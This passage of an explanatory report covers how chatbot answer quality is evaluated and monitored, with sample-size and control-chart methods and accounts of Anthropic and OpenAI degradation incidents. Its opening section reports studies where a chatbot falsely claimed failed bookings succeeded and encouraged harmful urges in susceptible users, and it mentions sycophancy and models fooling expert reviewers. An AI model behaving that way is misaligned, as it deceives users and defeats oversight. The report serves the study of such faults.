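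Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied more extreme behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with language models playing the users. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. After training on these ratings, the chatbot often told users that the booking had succeeded.

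In another setting, users described harmful urges, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging those urges. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background and encouraged their urges, while behaving properly with everyone else. Such a fault would barely change an average score, and standard tests for sycophancy largely missed it.

The countermeasures that Williams and colleagues tried worked only in part. Harmful encouragement persisted even when up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking chatbot stopped inventing bookings but started talking users out of travelling. The researchers tested only simulated users, which they had designed to give exploitable feedback. The results therefore show what behaviour training can produce when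 the reward permits it, but not how often real users would reward that behaviour.

Meta has run such an experiment with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart from users. About 0.1% of replies got one. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this reward had beside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared them in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts for each.

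| Weight on hearts | Hearts in live use | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in safety test | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are a clear case of optimising a proxy. People often gave a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts began ending conversations for no reason, sometimes in reply after reply. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

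The 28% rise is solid, but the 9.7% rise is less certain. Its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and Han and colleagues calculated it as if every prompt were independent. They assigned users, not prompts, to versions, and some users probably give many hearts, so the true interval is likely wider. The live test also didn't measure accuracy. They noticed that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and judged it useful mainly for tone and style.

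### How much of the blame belongs to preference data?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, late 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models, using three tests. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This complicates the idea that models flatter people because people reward flattery.

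But these small models learned from research datasets, and the study didn't test a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from live users. The source of the reward may matter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a theoretical paper from 2026, proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-reward answers that the model already tends to write. Whether they are overrepresented depends on who gave the feedback and what they were judging.

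*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people prefer answers that agree with them, using three sets of human preferences. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. People chose the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects judgments from five countries. Much of this preference was reasonable because the user was right.

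The datasets differed most where agreeing with the user was a mistake. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. OpenAI's account doesn't break down its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data this way. If ChatGPT's users rate answers as Chatbot Arena's voters do, the added reward could easily have encouraged flattery.

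Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a cause of sycophancy outside training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. An operator can therefore make a model more sycophantic by adding memory or user profiles, even if it never trains the model. If the operator then keeps whichever settings users approve of most, it may select for this effect without noticing.

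### Proposed remedies

OpenAI's first statement promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This helps when users eventually notice the fault. A Bing user who gets poor search results will eventually try another search engine, so the number of sessions can reveal the problem. But HH won partly because people came back more often. If people return because a chatbot flatters them, choosing models by return visits rewards the flattery. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts were somewhat more likely to stay, but neither hearts nor retention measures whether the answers were correct.

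Another remedy is to limit the errors allowed in any release. Hearts were one part of a weighted reward, so a large enough gain in hearts could make up for a loss of helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest instead counting hearts only when a reply is helpful enough. The city could similarly refuse any version whose error rate per answer is more than one percentage point higher than the current version's. It would then reject Version B, which has an error rate of 9% instead of 5%, however much residents liked it.

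Enforcing a limit requires checking enough answers to tell whether the new version exceeds it. If experts check 500 random answers from each version and both have an error rate of about 5%, the difference between them has a margin of error of ±2.7 points. Finding no significant difference would therefore not show that the new version is within the limit. Reducing the margin to ±1 point takes about 3,650 answers per version, or roughly 600 hours of checking in total. Testing both versions on the same logged questions would usually reduce the number of answers needed. The limit also has to cover the right fault, which for HH would have been sycophancy.

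Delayed ratings let people see the outcome before they judge. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as learning that a television lacked the required resolution. A language model supplied the training ratings. The researchers then had 200 people each use one of the assistants, rate it, learn whether their purchase met their requirements, and rate it again.

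| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test on immediate ratings would have found the two assistants about equal. People's initial satisfaction correlated significantly with how useful the assistant had been to them, except when the assistant was trained on immediate ratings. Training for immediate approval may therefore have made approval a less informative measure of usefulness. However, the products and purchases weren't real, and the outcome was simple to simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex situations with long chains of consequences will be harder. For the benefits assistant, a simulated outcome would have to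 come from the current rules.

Expert judgement could have stopped HH, since the testers noticed a problem that wasn't visible in the numbers. But one correct warning doesn't show how often testers are right, and an operator rarely learns whether a release it blocked would have done harm. A model trained to be convincing can also fool experts, a risk Wen and colleagues raise for developers who only spot-check answers. Experts need time and independent evidence. In the city's case, the experts would be caseworkers and the evidence would be the current rules. They should record their objections before they see the approval figures, so that a popular version doesn't get an easier review.

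## Would monitoring show that answers had got worse?

The city's caseworkers can review a version of the benefits assistant before its release, but its answers may get worse afterwards, and ordinary software monitoring may not show it. Such monitoring works well for outright failures. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records that about 10% of requests to its Sonnet and Opus models began to fail at 17:23 UTC on June 16, 2026, and that the company posted a notice six minutes later. But when Anthropic began sending some requests to the wrong servers in August 2025, those servers returned worse answers without error messages, and the company took 30 days to deploy a fix.

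Five kinds of change could lower the quality of the city's answers without an error message.

| What changes | Example | What the log needs to record |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier replaces the model with a newer version | Model version |
| The instructions | Someone adds "keep answers short", and the assistant stops mentioning exceptions | Version of the system prompt |
| The documents | The reporting limit falls from 30 days to 10, but the old page stays in the collection | Pages retrieved, with their dates |
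| The serving system | One group of servers runs the model with a wrong setting | Server and type of hardware |
| The questions | A new heating grant brings questions that no page covers | Topic of the question |

A new model version can make answers worse, as happened when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users. An operator can use the details in the last column to compare slices of traffic, meaning groups of answers that share a recorded feature such as the server that produced them.

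### Control charts

Even if nothing changes, the measured error rate goes up and down by chance. A control chart, a tool that factories have used since the 1920s, helps an operator tell this variation from a real change. The operator plots the same measure every day or week, with a line at its usual level and limits that chance alone rarely exceeds. For an error rate p measured on n answers, the customary limits are

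p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose the city's experts check 500 random answers every week, which takes about 42 hours. If the usual error rate is 5%, the chart's limits are 2.1% and 7.9%, so 40 or more wrong answers raise an alarm. A false alarm of this kind will happen about once in seven years. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the chart has a 94% chance of raising an alarm in the first week. But if the rate rises to 6%, which means 200 more wrong answers a day, the chance is only about 4% a week, and the city would wait 24 weeks on average for an alarm.

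The city could set the limits at two standard errors instead of three, and investigate whenever the experts find at least 35 wrong answers. The average time to detect a rise to 6% would fall to about five weeks, but there would be a false alarm every seven or eight months.

A cumulative sum chart makes better use of the same weekly counts because it carries over results from earlier weeks. Each week the city adds the number of wrong answers minus 27.5 to a running total, resets the total to zero if it is negative, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. At the usual error rate, experts find about 25 wrong answers a week, so the total keeps returning to zero. If the error rate rises to 6%, they find about 30, and the total grows by an average of 2.5 a week. The alarm then comes after about eight weeks, while false alarms occur only about once in six years. The ordinary chart detects large, sudden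 faults faster, so it makes sense to run both.

### How many answers it takes

An operator can also compare two periods, such as the weeks before and after an update. The number of answers to check depends on the risks the operator accepts. By convention, the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (the power). The number needed in each period is then approximately

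n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates before and after. Telling 5% from 6% takes 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001, or about 8,150 answers per period. At five minutes each, that is about 680 hours of expert time for each period. If the city already knows the old rate precisely from long records, it needs only about half as many answers in the new period.

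Faults that affect a small part of the traffic are much harder to detect in the overall error rate. The assumed fault in the table raises the error rate from 5% to 30% in the answers it affects.

| Share of answers affected | Error rate in all traffic | Answers to check per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 5.2% | 190,000 |
| 2% | 5.5% | 31,000 |
| 16% | 9.0% | 640 |
| 100% (a test within the affected slice) | 30% | 35 |

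The fault is equally severe in every row. When it affects 2% of traffic, the total moves by only half a point, and detecting that change would require checking 31,000 answers in each period, which would take about 2,600 hours. Within the affected slice, 35 answers are enough to detect the fault. (The formula gives 32, and a slightly more cautious version gives 35.) The city's assistant produces 400 answers a day in that slice, but a random sample of 500 from all traffic would include about ten of them.

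The city doesn't know in advance which slice to check. If it tests 40 slices at the 5% level, it should expect two false alarms each time. At a significance level of 0.01%, it should expect one false alarm in 250 rounds, but it would need about 100 answers per slice instead of 35, or 4,000 in each round. Experts can't check that many every day, so the city would have to use a program to check them.

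An automated grader is more useful for detecting a change in the error rate than for estimating the rate. If the true error rate rises from 5% to 6%, the rate on the city's dashboard rises from 8.25% to 8.90%. Detecting this takes about 29,000 graded answers per period, which the assistant produces in a day and a half. Detecting even the half-point rise would take less than six days of traffic per period. But the comparison works only if the grader's error rates stay the same.

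### When the questions change

A rise in the total error rate doesn't always mean that the chatbot has changed. Suppose the assistant gets 17% of hard questions wrong and 2% of easy ones, and hard questions make up 20% of traffic. The total error rate is

0.20 × 17% + 0.80 × 2% = 5.0%

If new rules on self-employment raise the share of hard questions to 30%, it becomes

0.30 × 17% + 0.70 × 2% = 6.5%

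This is mix shift, a change in which questions people ask. The assistant answers each kind of question as well as before, but residents receive 300 more wrong answers a day. Restoring last month's model won't fix this.

To separate the two causes, the city can apply the old shares of hard and easy questions to the new error rates. In this case the adjusted rate is still 5.0%, so the whole rise comes from the change in the mix of questions. The adjustment can also show that answers have got worse when the total error rate has barely changed. Suppose errors rise to 20% on hard questions and 3% on easy ones, while the share of hard questions falls to 12%. The total is still about 5.0%, but the adjusted rate is 6.4%.

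Adjustment works only for differences that the city records. If the city classifies questions only by benefit, and people start asking about more complicated households within each benefit, the harder questions will make the assistant appear to have got worse.

### Replaying fixed questions

The city can avoid mix shift by sending the same test questions to the live assistant every night. The test uses reference answers, like an offline evaluation, but runs on the system residents use, with its current documents, instructions and servers.

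Using the same questions also makes changes easier to detect. Suppose the city replays 300 questions, and the assistant gets six wrong that it used to get right, but none right that it used to get wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this one-sided would happen by chance about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). Chatbots can give different answers to the same prompt, so the city should repeat the six questions before alerting an engineer.

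Someone has to keep the reference answers current. If the city shortens the reporting limit to 10 days without updating the test, the program will mark the outdated answer right and the correct one wrong. The fixed set also doesn't cover new kinds of question, and 300 replays will rarely trigger a fault that affects few requests.

Outsiders can run such tests too. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a daily test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a fixed set of programming tasks. The test's operators have no ties to AI developers and set it up because of Anthropic's faults in 2025. A test like this needs many tasks, because with 50 tasks and a success rate near 50%, one day's result has a margin of error of ±14 percentage points.

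### Six changes that made Claude worse

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of lower-quality answers, in September 2025 and April 2026. Each describes three overlapping changes.

| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
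| Wrong setting on some servers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| Faulty method of choosing the next word | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4–12 | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | Claude Code users on the default setting |
| Loss of earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | Claude Code sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
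| Instruction to write less | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | Claude Code |

Anthropic published shares of traffic only for the misrouted requests. It didn't say how much worse the answers were in any of the three 2025 cases.

### August and September 2025

According to Anthropic's own account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the misrouted requests went to servers configured for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could accept much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made misrouting much more common, and the worst hour came on August 31. A user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to get the same server for later messages, so the damage fell on fewer users. Even so, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service the share of misrouted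 Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

The wrong setting affected servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code had obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was harder to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, then picks one of the more likely words. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find those words, and with some server configurations the method dropped the most likely one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the flaw until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

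Anthropic normally checked changes before release with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks by engineers and a trial on a small group of users. Its evaluations didn't pick up the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A wrong word in the middle of a task may not make the task fail, though a user watching would notice it. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

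Users began complaining about Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic found it hard to tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Some users are always complaining that a chatbot has got worse. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) collected complaints posted on Reddit during one week in August 2026 and found people who thought that Perplexity, DeepSeek, Gemini, Codex or Claude had declined. By late August 2025, the complaints about Claude were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to investigate. When they surged on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change, because it had no clear way to link reports to recent changes.

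Privacy rules slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so they couldn't examine many of the exchanges needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic thanked users in its September 9 status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that had helped it find and isolate two of the bugs.

Anthropic promised evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones, and continuous quality tests on its production systems. It also planned tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy, and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who thought Anthropic was relying too heavily on evaluations. He pointed to an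 apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check that one small piece of a program gives the expected result. This is a good point about the faulty word choice, because an engineer can specify exactly which candidates the method should return and test for them without judging an answer's quality.

### March and April 2026

The faults of 2026 were in Claude Code and related products, not in the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models, was unaffected. A nightly test that sent questions through the API would therefore have missed all three changes, even if it had covered every server.

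The first change was a deliberate one in March, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Its evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic knew about the loss but misjudged how much users would mind, so monitoring had not failed here. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic restored the higher effort in April.

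The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so the model can see why it took each step. To save users money, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted reasoning again at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes the bug also used up people's usage limits faster.

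The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic calls long-idle sessions a corner case, but they were normal for Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools. He had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones (Willison, 2026). A test set built from what developers consider typical use would have left out most of his use.

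On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic had started looking into complaints in early March, but it again had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor internal use reproduced the problems at first. It says users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible. It doesn't mention privacy limits as an obstacle this time. By then it had lost some goodwill because of the delay, and Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses.

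Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public, and that it would run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changed the system prompt and test what each line did. Changes that might lower intelligence would get a longer trial period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout. It also planned to give its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. When engineers gave Opus 4.7 that access, it found the bug in the old code change, while Opus 4.6 did not.

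### What earlier detection would have needed

If 30% of answers to misrouted requests had been wrong, instead of 5%, Anthropic would have needed to check 190,000 answers per period during the first weeks to see the fault in Sonnet 4's total error rate. A nightly replay of 300 questions would have sent only two or three to the wrong servers. At the peak of the misrouting, about 640 answers would have been enough, but by then users were already complaining loudly. Sending the same test questions to each group of servers could have revealed the fault in August with about 35 answers per group, or 100 with the stricter threshold. If the real loss of quality was smaller, each test would have needed more answers.

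These tests would not have required access to users' conversations. An operator can also record the server and software version for each request without keeping its text. A program could have scanned the outputs for foreign characters and given engineers only a count for each server. The program would have raised some false alarms, for instance when a user asked for a Thai translation, but a sudden increase in the count on one type of chip would still have been suspicious.

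Catching the April faults required tests that were more like actual use. A simulated session with a pause of over an hour could have exposed the lost reasoning, as long as it ran on the public version without the company's internal experiments. Detecting the effect of the instruction to write less required the right tasks and enough of them. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 3% drop was in percentage points. If the share of tasks completed fell from 70% to 67%, detecting the drop would take about 3,800 tasks per version by the same formula, or fewer if both versions worked on the same tasks.

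Gradual rollouts make the comparison fairer, because the old and new versions receive questions at the same time. But Anthropic already used small trial groups in 2025, and a group that is too small can miss a real decline, as any small sample can. Testing every change for longer would also delay improvements, including fixes.

### Incidents at other companies

Users of other companies' models made similar reports in 2026. In August, users of xAI's chatbot Grok received nonsensical answers while the company said its services remained operational, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). Users of the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-5 models reported garbled and repeated text during complex coding tasks. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* links this to heavy load on Zhipu's systems.

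OpenAI's status notices are short. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of a notice from May, shows that OpenAI was investigating reports that the model was "performing worse for some users", and that the incident ended two days later. In August, GPT-5.6 Terra returned incomplete or malformed answers for about 11 hours, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026). OpenAI's October notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), didn't initially specify whether the answers were worse or only slower. Garbled text is easy to notice, but status pages can list only the faults that someone has found, so they are poor evidence of how often a chatbot starts giving fluent but less accurate answers.

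OpenAI's investigation of its coding agent Codex in October 2025 shows how much work it can take to follow up complaints when the cause is unclear. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports for the Codex team that public complaints had increased since mid-September, but neither the main product metrics nor the team's own use gave immediate evidence of a problem. OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to work only on this for a week. They examined more than 100 user reports a day and removed over 60 optional settings to simplify the system. All employees had to use the same setup as customers, a measure that Anthropic partly adopted six months later.

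The engineers found no single large fault behind the complaints, but they did find several small ones, including a bug that could make Codex switch languages mid-sentence and affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also did worse after repeatedly summarising a long conversation to make room for more, and a growing share of sessions used this feature. People had also connected more outside tools to Codex over time, so some of the decline may have come from a change in the mix of sessions.

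Slicing the data helped OpenAI investigate its hardware. The team trained models that used details such as software version, time of day and server type to predict whether users would keep using Codex. These models and separate tests on each type of hardware both pointed to slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI then retired. It also changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware. Two months earlier, Anthropic had no such way to link complaints to their causes.

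The search still missed a fault, which the developer John Zachary Fitch discovered. A security change had altered the settings that Codex passed to other programs. Fitch explains that the fault affected only certain setups and gave no obvious error message. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* dates the first affected release to October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, with benchmarks and steps to reproduce the fault, and OpenAI fixed it that month.

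## Which errors leave no trace in the logs, and how else can they be found?

The faults in Claude and Codex all changed what the systems wrote or did, so a complete log could in principle have revealed them. Other errors happen outside the conversation, so an expert could read everything the benefits assistant has written without finding them.

### What the record can't contain

Two residents ask the assistant whether they have to report a new job, and it correctly tells both to do so within 10 days. One reports it on day 3. The other puts the form aside and sends it on day 25. Their conversations are identical, so only the city's case records show that the second resident missed the deadline. The city can match those records to conversations only if residents log in to use the assistant.

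The logs also lack any facts the user never mentions. A resident asks how much housing supplement she can get, and the assistant gives the right amount for someone living alone. Her brother moved in last month, which lowers the amount, but she doesn't know this matters, so she doesn't mention it. An expert reading the exchange would probably mark the answer correct. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from California's version of SNAP, the American food assistance programme. Elderly or disabled people can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but other adults can't, so the right answer depends on who is asking.

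Even case records can't show what a better answer would have achieved. Suppose 60% of residents who ask the assistant about a new job report it on time. The records would show the same 60% whether the assistant helped, because only 45% would have reported on time without it, or did harm, because 70% would have done so after reading the city's web page.

Some people never appear in the log. A resident who has no smartphone, or who reads little English, may never ask a question. GOV.UK Chat is so far available only in a smartphone app, and Rutgers, an American university, describes research that found food assistance websites rarely offer chatbots or help in Spanish. Other residents ask ChatGPT about city benefits, where the city can't see their questions. Residents who give up halfway do leave a record, but it is ambiguous.

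Finally, the operator may not be allowed to read some conversations. Suppose every conversation contains the same number of answers, and privacy rules keep the city's reviewers out of the 10% that mention an illness or disability. The rules for these residents are complicated, and 14% of the answers they get are wrong. In the other 90% of conversations, 4% of answers are wrong. The true error rate is 5%, but the reviewers will measure 4% however many answers they read. They can conclude only that the overall rate is between 3.6%, if all the unread answers are right, and 13.6%, if all of them are wrong. The city could ask residents for permission to read their conversations, but those who agree may have simpler cases than those who refuse.

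### The barriers that NIST collected

The most systematic list of such problems is NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues published in March 2026. The researchers started with 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops with 33 federal employees, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a NIST consortium. (The report gives a total of over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) The collection grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted statements from the papers and workshops into six categories. The last column of the table applies these categories to the benefits assistant.

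| Category | NIST's question | A question for the city |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Has the error rate risen since last month? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do all servers reply equally fast? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Do residents understand the answers? |
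| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Can someone trick it into revealing another resident's case? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Does the city delete conversations on time? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do more people get the benefits they are entitled to? |

Answer quality and the barriers to measuring it both fall under several of these categories. Besides the lack of reference answers, practitioners mentioned the work of tracking performance over long periods, which some measurements require. They expected that users would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would respond. They also saw a conflict between understanding what a system does and respecting its users' privacy. Removing names may not resolve this conflict, because timestamps and details of what someone did can be enough to identify them.

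Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. The report records what practitioners find difficult but doesn't measure how many errors each barrier hides. The city can therefore use it to decide where to look for errors, but can't use it to estimate how many it will find.

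### Expert review in the GOV.UK Chat pilots

Expert review of random conversations finds false answers to the questions people actually ask. The Government Digital Service used expert review in its two public pilots, though it doesn't say how it chose the conversations. In the web pilot, it scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs, out of 23,838 questions asked. In the app study, it reviewed answers to 1,338 questions within the assistant's scope, about half of the 2,670 asked.

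The Government Digital Service uses six evaluation criteria: groundedness; relevance and answer rate; factual accuracy; factual completeness; reliability; and safety for the government's reputation. Scoring completeness separately is useful because an answer can be accurate and still leave out a condition that applies to the user. The accuracy score rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%.

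User satisfaction with GOV.UK Chat hardly changed between two studies. According to the Government Digital Service's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), just under 65% of users were satisfied in a 2023 test, when answers were less accurate than the team wanted. In the later app study, 64% were satisfied. This fits other evidence that users often can't tell how accurate an answer is, but supports it only weakly. The later figure comes from 45 survey responses, so its margin of error is about ±14 percentage points. The two groups of users also differed, and slower answers may have offset some of the benefit of better ones.

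The web pilot could provide better evidence, because the team reviewed the 2,135 questions that its 576 survey respondents had asked. If the team also scored the answers, it could compare their accuracy between satisfied and dissatisfied respondents. It hasn't published such a comparison.

GOV.UK Chat has since become available to all users of the government's app. In the first seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports the same level of performance as in the pilot. If all the questions were within scope and the chatbot answered 88% of them with 90% accuracy, about 1,300 answers would have fallen short of the standard, though many would have been incomplete rather than false.

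Reviewers check answers against the guidance published on GOV.UK, so they could miss an answer that repeats an outdated page. They also see only the text. The assistant tells people not to share personal information and filters out any they do share. This protects users, but if the filter removes a fact that affects the answer, neither the model nor the reviewer can use it.

The city could reduce this problem by having its experts also mark whether each answer depends on a fact that the assistant should have asked about. The housing supplement answer would then fail, although the expert still wouldn't know about the brother. The government team used other methods to study what people do after reading an answer. In the web pilot, 99 people each attempted five timed tasks, and 15 people kept diaries for a week, supplemented by 30 hours of video interviews and observations. Such studies can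 reveal misunderstandings that don't appear in any log, but 15 people are too few to estimate how common they are.

### Outside audits with known questions

An outside auditor can test the chatbot without the logs. The auditor writes questions with known answers, asks the chatbot as any user could, and publishes the results even if they are unfavorable to the operator.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, describes one of the largest audits of this kind. In it, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Professional journalists assessed the answers to questions about news and current affairs. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, and 31% had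 serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions. The EBU (2025) found major accuracy problems in 20%.

The 20% is the closest of these figures to an error rate per answer. Gemini raises the 45% considerably, since 76% of its answers had a significant problem, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%. The models are a year old, and current ones may do better. The four assistants had already improved since an earlier BBC study, though the EBU warns against comparing the combined results directly with that study, which included only one publisher.

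Full Fact's more recent audit is closer to the work of a benefits office. The charity's staff scored ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The models were reliable on many questions, but several presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A reviewer reading such an answer in a log might well pass it, because the user hasn't said where she lives and the answer is correct for some people who might ask. The auditors noticed the missing caveat because they had written out beforehand what a full answer should contain.

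Repeating questions daily is a good way to find inconsistent answers, but it adds little coverage. Asking the same 22 questions every day for 70 days produces 1,540 answers per chatbot. If answers to the same question on different days have a correlation of 0.8, the formula for clustered answers shows that they provide only about as much information as 27 independent answers. The measured error rate also depends on which questions the auditor chose, so it can't be read as the share of wrong answers that users get.

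The form of a question can also affect a chatbot's measured accuracy. Gosciak and colleagues put 89 questions in two forms to a chatbot that the company Nava had built for benefits caseworkers. It got 85% right when the questions were multiple choice and 76% when they were open-ended, which is how people normally ask.

Auditors also have to test the chatbot that people use. Using a script to send questions to a copy is faster than typing them into the real one, but *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that the two may behave differently. It recommends at least a small manual audit to check that the copy behaves like the original. For example, a copy of the benefits assistant with the same model but newer documents would give the 10-day limit while the real one was still telling residents 30 days.

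### Trials that measure what people achieve

Auditors usually know which facts to put in a question and what to do with the answer, but a resident may know neither. A randomised trial can measure how well people do with a chatbot compared with similar people who don't have it.

Gosciak and colleagues ran such a trial with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who averaged about four years of experience. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, which were difficult because they were based on common errors in SNAP cases. A control group of 31 caseworkers worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be right, varying the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

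Caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly without a chatbot. They answered 57% correctly with chatbots that were 53–73% accurate, 73% with chatbots that were 80–93% accurate, and 76% with chatbots that were 96–100% accurate. A log of the most accurate chatbots' suggestions would contain almost no errors, even though 24% of the caseworkers' answers were still wrong. Caseworkers often rejected good suggestions, especially on hard questions, where they answered only 65% correctly even with a perfect chatbot.

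They also accepted bad ones. The next table covers the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Difficulty | Correct with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

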